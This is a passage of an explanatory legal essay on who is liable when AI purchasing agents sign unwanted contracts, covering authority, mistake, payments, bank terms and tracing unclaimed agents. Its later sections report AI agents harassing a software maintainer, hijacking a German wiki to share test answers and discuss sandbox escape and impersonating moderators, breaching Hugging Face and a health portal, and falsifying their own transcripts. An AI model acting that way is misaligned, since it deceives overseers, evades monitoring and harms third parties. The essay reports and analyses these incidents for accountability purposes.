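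The adjudicator treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. According to Lerners, he found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him inaccurate information, and that Moffatt relied on the information and lost money. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal awarded damages for a careless statement by the airline's chatbot. It did not enforce a contract made by the chatbot, so the case doesn't prove that a company must honour whatever its AI promises, although it is often cited for that. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. The case also involved a company's own chatbot answering its own customer, so it doesn't settle what happens when a buyer's agent signs a supplier's terms.

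A Chinese court reached a different result in December 2025. A Mr Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The chatbot said he would get 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court found no binding promise because the AI wasn't a legal person, its statement didn't express the provider's will, and Liang couldn't reasonably rely on model-generated text. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* adds that the ruling, now final, means AI can't act as an agent or representative.

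The two decisions are fairly easy to reconcile. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its own service, and it knew its own fares. The Chinese provider offered a general tool with prominent warnings about accuracy, and it could not reasonably be expected to know every campus in China. Neither case involved a user who had sent software to make purchases.

### What authority the packaging agent had

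Actual authority is the power an agent reasonably believes its principal has given it. Because it is odd to ask what software reasonably believes, a court could instead ask what a sensible employee would have understood from the same instructions. An employee with the same budget and payment limit would probably not think he could sign a $32,400 contract. Read literally, her limits leave some room for argument, but the 12-month maximum in her fuller mandate would remove it.

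Apparent authority depends on what the supplier reasonably believes because of something the owner said or did. She might create it by telling suppliers that the agent handles her purchasing, or by paying for its earlier orders without complaint. Limits she sets privately don't reduce it. If she has let the agent buy $200 of boxes from a supplier every month for a year, that supplier can reasonably expect her to honour the next order. But those orders give the supplier less reason to think the agent can make a three-year commitment.

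### Whether the supplier knew it was dealing with software

The owner's position is weakest if the agent wrote from her usual email address and signed her name, because the supplier would have thought it was dealing with her. The contract looks like her own act, and she gave the agent the account that made it look that way. Proving that software wrote the emails wouldn't help her, because under section 9 of UETA the acts of her own software count as hers. Her private budget wouldn't help either, because the supplier didn't know about it.

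If the messages carried a clear AI label, the contract could still bind the owner. The statutes exist to let people do business through software, and the supplier could assume that somebody had set the agent to work. But the label gives the supplier more reason to check an unusual order. The owner might also cite the Hangzhou court's view that people can't reasonably rely on generated text. That argument would be hard to win, because she sent the agent out so that suppliers would rely on its orders.

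Her position would be much stronger if the supplier had received a credential stating her $10,000 limit and accepted the order anyway. A court would be unlikely to shorten the contract to the 11 months she could afford, since neither side agreed to that. More likely, it would find that there was no three-year contract and that she owed for any boxes she had kept.

### Absurd terms and the law of mistake

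Suppose the agent had swapped two numbers and agreed to pay $36 a month for 900 months. The total would still be $32,400, but the contract would last 75 years. Any supplier would realise that something had gone wrong. American courts can release one side from a contract if it made a serious mistake about a basic assumption and the other side knew, or had reason to know, of the mistake. The same rule would probably release the dealer from the $1 Chevrolet deal, since the customer can hardly have thought the dealer meant it.

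The real packaging contract is harder to escape because its terms are ordinary. They are bad for this shop, but the supplier may have had no reason to know that. American law also generally puts the risk of a mistake on someone who knew she had limited information and went ahead anyway, which closely describes an owner who lets an agent sign contracts she won't read.

The leading case on mistakes by software is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's outside price data, and soon few orders were left. The exchange's software then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had borrowed to trade, buying ether for them at whatever price was available. B2C2's program used a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250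 times the market rate, when it found too few other orders, so B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would willingly pay such a price. The court asked what B2C2's programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the default as a precaution and had not known that others would trade with it by mistake. The court held, four to one, that the contracts stood and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked how the trades would have looked to a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances.

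The majority's test suited programs that always give the same output for the same input, because a programmer had chosen the rule that set the price. It doesn't settle whose knowledge matters when a language model picks the terms. Neither the shop owner nor the model's developer chose 36 months. *Quoine* also involved professional traders on a platform whose rules made completed trades irreversible, and it doesn't bind American courts.

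The gap could matter a lot when the supplier uses an agent too. The supplier's agent might write in its log that the buyer has obviously confused months with dollars, then accept the order anyway. If only a human's knowledge counts, the supplier didn't know about the mistake and can hold the buyer to the deal. Mance's approach would avoid that result, since a reasonable person looking at a 75-year order for boxes would see the mistake.

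### If the owner accepts the first delivery

A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by later accepting it, in words or conduct, which makes the act binding. The principal normally has to know the important facts. If the owner finds a month's supply of boxes at the door, assumes the agent made a single order, and pays the $900, she has probably not ratified the three-year term. She owes for the boxes she used but can dispute the other $31,500.

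If the invoice says "month 1 of 36", the supplier has a much better argument. She may be bound even if she didn't read it, particularly if she pays several more like it. If she keeps taking boxes at the discounted price after reading the contract, she has almost certainly accepted all of it, because a principal can't ratify the discount without the length. She should object in writing as soon as she learns of the term, preferably before she uses the boxes.

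This is more complicated when the agent also pays the bills. The agent can't ratify its own unauthorised contract, because ratification has to come from the owner or someone with authority to give it. But if six payments leave the owner's bank account without her noticing, the supplier will take them as approval, and may become more confident that the agent can make further deals.

On the tool view, the contract was hers from the start, so none of this is needed to form it. Accepting a delivery would still weaken any claim that she made a serious mistake, because someone who makes that claim is expected to act on the mistake when she discovers it.

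### A signature borrowed from an employee

Suppose the agent signs the packaging contract as "Ben Ortiz, purchasing manager". Ortiz works at the shop but has never heard of the deal. Section 9 of UETA would not attribute the signature to him, because it wasn't his act. The Model Law would give the same result, because its default rule attributes the system's actions to the person who used it.

The owner can't rely on the false name so easily. A signature doesn't legally have to be the signer's own name, and a court could find that her software adopted "Ben Ortiz" as a way of signing for the shop. She would have a much stronger defence if a hacker outside the business had used Ortiz's name, because she wouldn't have set the hacker to work. Logs and login records would help show whether the software or a hacker had used the name.

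The supplier might want to escape the contract too. If it agreed to three years of deliveries because it trusted Ortiz from earlier dealings, the false signature may count as a misrepresentation that lets the supplier cancel. If it would have sold the boxes to the shop whoever signed, the false name probably has little effect on the contract.

Ortiz is most at risk if the document includes a personal guarantee, a promise by the signer to pay if the business doesn't. Suppliers often ask small firms for one. He never made that promise, so he shouldn't owe anything, and a supplier that sued him would have to prove that the signature was his act. But he could weaken his position if he learned of the guarantee and said nothing while the supplier kept delivering on credit.

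The Andon Labs employees whose names Mona used were in a different situation, because its emails concerned an alcohol licence, not a contract. Swedish law would govern the consequences, and a public office may refuse an application over a false name that a private supplier would have been willing to overlook.

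## Undoing a bad deal and deciding who pays

Suppose the shop owner learns about the packaging contract when she opens an invoice marked "month 3 of 36". Her agent has already paid $1,800, and $30,600 is still to come. How much she ends up paying depends partly on what she does in the next few days, but mostly on ordinary rules about payments and broken contracts. If she can't pay, or doesn't have to, someone else bears the loss, and the law is much less clear about who that should be.

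### The first few days

An owner in this position should do roughly the following:

1. Stop the agent, including any sub-agents and scheduled tasks. She should check what it was in the middle of doing, since it may have cancelled her old electricity supplier without signing up with a new one.
2. Withdraw its access. An app's access token may keep working after she changes her password, so she has to cancel tokens and card numbers separately. She should also tell her bank in writing that the agent may no longer make payments.
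3. Save the log before closing her account with the provider, because the provider may delete both together.
4. List everything that is still open, including signed contracts, promises in emails and free trials that turn into subscriptions. The list should include offers that nobody has answered yet. A supplier could accept one tomorrow, so she should withdraw them now.
5. Tell the supplier that she doesn't accept the contract.
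6. Avoid acting as though the deal stands. She should set the new boxes aside and stop any automatic payments.
7. Dispute the payments already made, before the deadline for doing so passes.

She should write to the supplier herself. The "EMERGENCY" emails from Andon Labs' café are a good reason not to let an agent do it. She could write: "My purchasing software agreed to a 36-month contract without my permission. I do not accept it. Please stop deliveries and tell me whether you want the unused boxes back." She should also tell other suppliers who have dealt with the agent that its authority has ended, because they can reasonably go on trusting it until they know.

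Stopping a recurring payment can take a few days. Under Citi's online user agreement, for example, the bank is liable for failing to stop one only if the customer asks at least three business days ahead. If her next $900 payment is due on a Friday, she has until Tuesday to ask.

### Why the contract outlasts the agent

Switching off the agent doesn't end the packaging contract, because the agent was never a party to it. If the contract is valid, it is between the owner and the supplier, and the boxes will keep coming. If the owner cancels the card, the payments stop but the debt keeps growing, and some contracts make all the remaining payments due as soon as the customer misses one.

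But she may owe much less than $30,600 if she breaks the contract. American courts normally award a seller what it lost, and the supplier saves the cost of making the remaining boxes. If each month's boxes cost $700 to make, it loses $200 a month in profit, or $6,800 over the remaining 34 months. It loses less if it would have struggled to supply both her and its other customers. The contract may set a higher fee for leaving early, though courts can refuse to enforce a fee far out of proportion to the likely loss.

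This gives both sides a reason to settle. The owner could offer, say, $3,000 to end the contract now, and a supplier facing a lawsuit over $6,800 might well accept. She should say in writing that the offer isn't an admission that she owes anything.

### Getting a payment back

How easily she can recover the $1,800 depends on how the agent paid.

| Method | How a payer tries to recover the money | Main difficulty when an agent paid |
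|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Disputes the charge with the card company | The payer gave the agent the card, and the goods may have arrived as described |
| Debit card or electronic transfer from a personal account | Reports an unauthorised transfer or another error to the bank | The transfer may count as authorised |
| Bank transfer from a business account | Asks the bank to recall the money, usually with the recipient's consent | A bank that followed the agreed security checks generally owes nothing |
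| Cryptocurrency | Asks the recipient to send it back | Usually nobody else can reverse the payment |

In a card dispute, the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, a process called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence such as a signed order. American consumers have 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to dispute it in writing. The card networks' own rules, which also cover business cards, often allow longer. The owner would have a weak case for the first two payments, since the boxes arrived. Her case would be better if the supplier charged her again after she had cancelled, but even if she won the dispute, the supplier could still sue her for the money.

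Bank transfers are harder to undo. If a business agrees to reasonable security checks and its bank follows them, American commercial law generally makes the business bear the loss from a payment that nobody there authorised. Citi's customers agree that its checks are reasonable and that a transfer may be final even if the account number doesn't match the recipient's name. An agent that gets one digit wrong could therefore send $900 to a stranger permanently. If a supplier instead debits an account without authorisation, a business typically has about two banking days to get its bank to return the debit, while a consumer has about 60 days.

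Cryptocurrency offers the least protection. The companies that issue some digital coins can freeze them, but they are unlikely to do so over an order for boxes. An owner who may need her money back should not let her agent use cryptocurrency, or should limit the agent to an amount she can afford to lose.

### How giving access can make a payment "authorised"

The best American protection for electronic payments is Regulation E, which covers transfers from consumers' accounts. It doesn't cover the shop's business account, but it would apply if the owner used an agent for her household shopping. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and there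 may be no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer.

However, if the consumer gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer have permission, which is why the written notice in step 2 matters. For example, someone who lends a nephew her debit card for groceries generally can't recover the $300 he spends on shoes.

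Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, asks how Regulation E applies when an agent with a customer's debit card orders 260 chicken nuggets. He leaves the question open, but the customer seems likely to lose. If the agent is only a tool, she made the purchase herself, and if it is more like a person, she gave it the card. The regulation also covers "incorrect" transfers, but the bank sent the amount requested. Lande points out that she would also have to show that she got no benefit, which would be hard if she ate the nuggets. She would have a better argument if someone had tricked her into handing over the card, because the official commentary treats payments made with a card obtained by fraud as unauthorised.

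Credit cards pose a similar problem because the federal $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges doesn't apply if whoever used the card had apparent authority. A merchant who receives a valid card number from a customer's own agent has little reason to doubt that authority.

The case is different if a thief steals her bank login from the company that runs her agent and empties her account. She gave the login to the company, not the thief, so she has a strong argument under Regulation E that the transfers were unauthorised. Under the regulation's commentary, a consumer's carelessness doesn't increase what she owes.

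### What the banks changed in late 2026

American banks have tried to settle these questions through their own terms. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi said in October it didn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. Some outside companies could still have read-only access. Bank of America restricted agents while it worked out who would be liable for the payments they authorise, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents.

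In November, Citi added a section on outside AI agents to its user agreement. Citi cautions customers against using these agents, and treats anything an agent does with a customer's login as authorised by the customer, even if the agent ignores the customer's instructions. If the login leaks, Citi also treats anything someone else does with it as authorised. The bank has no duty to investigate. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

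PNC and Citizens told customers they wouldn't reverse payments started by automated assistants, even mistaken ones, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Inteligencia (2026) in *AI Agent Liability*. PNC did this by changing its terms on 18 November, and Citizens by email. Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* already had a more general rule that customers who share a login are responsible for the other party's payments, including those that go beyond what the customer allowed. Wells Fargo followed within a week, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

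The banks have a fair point about passwords, because a bank that receives a correct login can't see what the customer told her agent. It would be odd to make the bank pay for every instruction she worded badly. But banks also have something to lose if agents work well. Albu reports that lenders told regulators agents could move customers' idle deposits into products paying more interest. Citi's exemption for its own tools gives customers another reason to stay with Citi and use its agents.

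These terms can't remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E, because the federal statute behind it doesn't let customers waive them. Citi's section makes an exception for applicable law when an agent misreads its instructions or exceeds its authority, but the sentence about leaked logins has no such exception, which probably makes it the most vulnerable in court. California is already examining whether the banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

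The shop owner gets little help from any of this. Under Citi's agreement, which covers small businesses as well as consumers, a business customer accepts responsibility for unauthorised access by employees or outsiders who use its login. She would do better to give her agent a separate account or card holding only what she is willing to lose.

### Who else might have to pay

Software can't pay damages, so those who might have to pay in the packaging case are the owner, her agent's provider, any marketplace or payment service involved, and the supplier.

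Under negligence law, people who cause harm by failing to take reasonable care can be made to pay for it. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Three minutes of human review costs the owner about $2. If one deal in 1,000 goes as badly as the packaging contract, review prevents an average loss of $32.40 per deal, so skipping it looks careless. A provider could be negligent too, perhaps for selling a purchasing agent that can't distinguish a monthly price from a total.

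The unpredictability of AI is a weak defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that defendants can be liable if they could foresee the kind of harm, even if they couldn't foresee exactly how it would come about. After so many published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, anyone who deploys one can foresee that it might do so. Conduct that seems reasonable today may also look negligent once the industry has settled on firmer standards, according to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, summarised in Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

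Under product liability law, a claimant might argue that an agent had a defective design, lacked safeguards or came without adequate warnings. Florida's attorney general has used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software.

Negligence and product liability claims work badly for an unwanted contract. American courts often reject them when the only harm is lost money, and leave the parties with whatever remedies their contracts provide. The European product liability directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data suffered by individuals, so it wouldn't help a shop with too many boxes either.

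The owner's claim against her provider will therefore depend largely on the provider's terms of service. Many software companies limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. For an agent that costs $20 a month, that is $240, less than 1 percent of the packaging contract. The supplier never agreed to those terms, so they don't limit its claims against the provider, though it still needs a legal basis for a claim. Frankfurt Kurnit makes the same point about consumers and regulators, and adds that courts may closely examine a disclaimer from a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent.

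Someone who isn't a provider's customer can sometimes sue the provider directly. A federal court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening candidates, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling concerned discrimination law and only allowed the case to go ahead, but it suggests that a provider's customers aren't always the only ones liable for what its software does.

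Strict liability would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. A small supplier would not have to prove what went wrong inside a language model. People would also have a reason to use agents less where they do more harm than good, which a negligence rule doesn't give to careful users. Blycha and colleagues regard the question as open, but worry that strict liability would deter people from using agents at all unless they had ways to manage the risk, including insurance. They have an interest in saying so, because they are proposing a system for managing that risk, but the concern is reasonable.

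### Blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to a shop owner who uses AI as well as to an AI company. The law would rule out an argument like Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

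AB 316 doesn't create strict liability. The claimant still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame. If the supplier sued the shop over a false statement by its agent, the owner couldn't use the defense that the AI had acted autonomously, but she could argue that the supplier had ignored a clear warning.

California is also testing in court what providers owe the public. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety.

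These are allegations, and the case won't decide who pays for an unwanted contract. It concerns models that OpenAI was developing and testing itself, so no separate customer could share the blame. But a ruling on which safeguards were adequate could influence what courts expect of providers in ordinary negligence cases.

### Control and the ability to prevent harm

The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that making whoever controlled the agent pay may reward those who control less. Suppose one provider checks every large contract and can stop its agent at any time, while another sells the same agent with no supervision. If the first is liable because it checks and the second avoids liability by not checking, providers have a reason not to check. An owner could likewise try to reduce her liability by giving vaguer instructions and never looking at the log.

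Kolt also argues that losses should fall on those best able to prevent or repair them. Who that is depends on the mistake. The owner can most easily prevent a contract that is too long for her shop, because she knows how long she plans to stay in business. If the agent misreads 36 months as 3, its provider can correct the fault for every customer at once. A bank is well placed to delay a payment to an account whose details have just changed, and the supplier could have asked a new customer to confirm a three-year order by phone.

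This test is fairer than one based only on control, and it removes the incentive to avoid checking, since a provider that could easily have checked is liable whether or not it did. It is also less predictable. Working out who could best have prevented a $900 loss may cost far more than $900, so small disputes need simple rules fixed in advance, even if those rules sometimes make the wrong person pay.

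### When the operator can't pay

None of these rules lets a supplier recover more than the liable party has. Suppose the shop is a limited company whose only asset is $10,000. The supplier has printed all 36 months of boxes with the shop's name, so it can't sell them to anyone else and loses the full $32,400. Even if it wins in court, it can collect only $10,000 and must bear the other $22,400, or 69 percent of the loss.

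This also weakens the shop's reason to be careful. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of such a loss each year, and human review costing $1,000 a year would reduce the chance to 0.5 percent. Review is worth the money overall because it lowers the average yearly loss from $1,620 to $162. But the shop can never lose more than $10,000, so review lowers its own average yearly loss from $500 to $50, a saving of $450 that doesn't cover the $1,000 cost.

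Compulsory insurance or a deposit could change that. The assumed premium in the table is the average loss plus 25 percent for the insurer's own costs.

| Arrangement | Shop's average yearly cost without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in assets, no insurance | $500 | $1,050 |
| Insurance for the full loss | $2,025 | $1,203 |
| Deposit of $32,400 | $1,620 | $1,162 |

With insurance or a deposit, review becomes the cheaper choice, and the supplier gets paid either way. But insurance encourages review only if the insurer can tell which shops review their agents' deals and charges them less. If every shop pays $2,025, review adds $1,000 to a shop's costs. Insurers could ask for logs or proof of spending limits, as some already ask about burglar alarms.

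The main objection is that such a requirement would burden small users most. The shop doesn't have $32,400 to deposit. Borrowing it at 8 percent would cost $2,592 a year in interest, more than the average loss the deposit is meant to cover. A large retailer could already pay for its agents' mistakes and would hardly notice the rule. Small shops might have to give up agents or use them secretly.

Lawmakers could reduce the burden by linking the required cover to what an agent can promise. If suppliers check a signed limit of $10,000 before accepting an order, the shop's existing $10,000 covers its agent's contracts, as long as the shop keeps that money available. The limit wouldn't cap losses from a false statement or a leaked password, so some insurance might still be necessary. Providers could buy it for all their customers under one policy, and they have the best records of how often their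 agents go wrong.

For now, the owner should check her existing insurance, because American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding claims involving generative AI from general business policies. A supplier can ask an unfamiliar agent for proof of insurance or payment in advance. If the deal goes wrong, insurance is of little use to a supplier that can't find out whose agent placed the order.

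## Tracing an agent that nobody claims

Suppose a packaging supplier prints a 36-month supply of boxes for a new customer, "Anna from purchasing", and delivers the first batch to a rented storage unit. The first $900 payment arrives, the second fails, and Anna's email address stops working. The supplier suspects Anna was an AI agent and needs to find a person or company to bill.

An agent needs accounts, money and a computer, and it usually gets these from companies that keep records, so a determined investigator can often find the person behind it. But a supplier that dealt with the agent has no right to see most of those records, and some of them disappear within weeks.

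### Following the records

| Step | Who holds the record | What it may show | Who can usually get it | Where the search may end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | The email service, marketplace or social network | A name, a recovery phone number and the internet addresses used to sign in | Police, or a private party with a subpoena | A stolen or throwaway account |
| Payment source | The payer's bank or card company | An identity the bank has checked | Police, or a private party with a subpoena | A stolen card, or cryptocurrency from a private wallet |
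| Hosting | The cloud company or internet provider | Who rented the computer and when it ran | Police, or a private party with a subpoena | A hacked server, or a reseller abroad |
| Model provider's records | The company that runs the model | The instructions, the agent's replies and the customer's account | Police with a warrant; a private party's rights are less clear | Deleted logs, or a model the operator downloaded |
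| Operator | The person who set the agent to work | The goal, the limits and the full log | Police with a warrant, or the other side in a lawsuit | A deleted machine |

The supplier should start with what it already has. The routing information in Anna's emails shows which service sent them, and the supplier's payment company can identify the bank that issued the card. The supplier should immediately ask each of these companies to keep its records, because the next steps are slow. American police can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they apply for access.

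Without help from the police, the supplier usually has to go to court to get names. In the United States, it can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to send subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. English courts can order an innocent company to name a wrongdoer who used its services. Records held abroad take longer to get. Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a provider in another member state to produce evidence within ten days, but only in criminal cases.

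The payment is usually the best lead, because banks have to check who their customers are, while an email service may accept any name. But the bank may only be able to name a company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing its owners. The supplier might then need another subpoena, this time for the firm that registered the company.

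The model provider's records can show what the operator asked the agent to do. American law generally stops email services from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, but how far this protects instructions to an AI model is unsettled. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A supplier asking about somebody else's agent may get less, because the provider would not be the defendant. The supplier also has to identify the provider, which is difficult because an email rarely shows which model wrote it. Providers often delete business customers' prompts after about 30 days.

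If the agent used a stolen account, the supplier will trace the order to the victim of the theft. If the operator ran a downloadable model on a home computer, no model provider will have a record of it, though the payment may still identify the operator. If several agents share a company's login, the supplier can tell from the records which company placed the order, but not which agent. That is enough for the supplier to seek payment, but the company still has to find out which agent to switch off.

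The search also has to be worth its cost. A lawyer may charge more to obtain a single subpoena than the $900 owed for one month's boxes, so the supplier would probably write off a single month. It has more reason to go to court over all 35 unpaid months, which come to $31,500.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an AI agent. He was following a policy that required human contributors, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes his attempts to find out who was running the agent.

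He had only public information. Following a reader's instructions, he collected the account's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it can't show who started the software or what they told it to do.

Shambaugh then asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. Anyone claiming the agent had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Other third parties could easily use the same test. It shows who controls an account now, so someone who had stolen the account would also pass.

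The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They told Shambaugh that the agent was a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had run it with OpenClaw, a program for running agents, and had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They denied ordering the attack and said they had mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, including "you respond, dont ask me".

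Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. He based this partly on the operator's message, which contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones. These are sensible clues, but nobody outside can check the operator's account. The operator also deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), and may have destroyed the best evidence by doing so.

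Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, and it was for anyone who had only its public posts. But GitHub, the hosting company and the model providers presumably had sign-in or billing records that a court could have ordered them to produce. Shambaugh had also found clues to the operator's location, but he kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The public still doesn't know the operator's name, partly because he chose not to pursue it.

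### The agents on a German wiki

The agents that took over DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming site, did little to hide where they came from. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The agents used the site as a message board to share answers to tests OpenAI had set them.

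*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May 2026, that a moderator started deleting their pages on 2 June, and that the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective published their findings on 4 September, 103 days after the first posts.

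The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed the hijacking until late August. The moderator had seen the pages in June but apparently treated them as spam. The researchers found them only because they were looking for AI agents on the internet. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website agents might be able to post on, and its suggestions included old wikis.

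A name like OpenAIResearcher is weak evidence, since anyone can type it. TechSpot lists better evidence, including page requests from ChatGPT and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. None of this proves who wrote a particular page, but an outsider would have struggled to fake all of it. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

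OpenAI could have settled the question much sooner. Its officials had known for weeks, according to Reuters' sources. Similarly, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's national health portal in June, but the company didn't tell the government until September, according to CPO Magazine.

Since then, volunteers have looked for other sites by searching for the agents' odd names and the phrases they often repeat. They say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the finds are small, and that most of the new sites have not been traced to any company.

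It is also unclear how many agents used the German wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves, but an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. Some posts discussed impersonating the site's moderators, so even a moderator's name on a page might not show who wrote it.

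### METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's records let investigators study what each agent had done. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

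OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board and 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had read, written and done. They linked messages to agents by searching the transcripts for the action that had posted each message. This worked well enough in a random sample of 100 messages that they concluded the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity.

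The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most transcripts also had small gaps. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better ones.

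Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The analysis produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues write that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on its own conduct. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

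OpenAI set the scope of the review, which covered little more than a week and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. This is a fair criticism, although the investigators got unredacted transcripts and published several findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

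Even with such good records, it is hard to say which agent was responsible. One agent, PHASEONE[big], gave out about 10 percent of all assignments on the message board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big], sometimes through other agents. PHASEONE[big] had the same task as an earlier agent, PHASEONE10841, which had started the message board. The two agents had nearly the same name and probably much the same aim, but they ran separately.

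### Thin and thick identification

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems in identifying an AI agent that nobody claims. Thin identification links each of the agent's acts to a human or company that might have to answer for it, much as banks check who owns an account. Thick identification distinguishes one lasting agent from another, so that a penalty can reach the agent that misbehaved. It requires dividing software into units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

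One argument for penalizing AI agents directly is that holding humans responsible won't be enough, because even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does. If a shop's employee attacks a customer, the law can punish the employee as well as the shop. Similarly, proponents want courts to be able to take away an agent's money or permissions. The agent would only have to change what it does when the likely consequences change, which doesn't require consciousness.

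They explain the need for thick identification with identical twins, one of whom is blamed whenever either behaves badly. If the other cares only about herself, punishing her sister won't deter her. But if each is equally happy when either succeeds, one will gladly take the punishment for both, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

With software, it's often unclear which of these situations applies. An agent can make 17 copies of itself for one job and delete them an hour later. The copies may share a model but have different instructions and memories. Agents running on different companies' models can work together closely enough to resemble one agent. Nobody can read a model's goals directly, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour, and two agents with different goals may behave the same way.

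An agent can also change gradually until little of the original remains. Mona, the manager of Andon Labs' café, first ran on Google's Gemini and later on GPT 5.5, but kept its name and job. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models, and the file describing the agent's personality included an instruction for the agent to update that file. If the operator had also erased the agent's memory of the attack, it isn't obvious that a penalty would have fallen on the agent that wrote the attack.

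The packaging supplier needs only thin identification. It wants to recover $31,500 from somebody who can pay, whether or not Anna is still the same agent. The case for thick identification depends on agents that have their own money and run for months with little supervision. Most current agents have an owner who can change their instructions or switch them off, which is simpler than trying to deter them.

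### The Algorithmic Corporation

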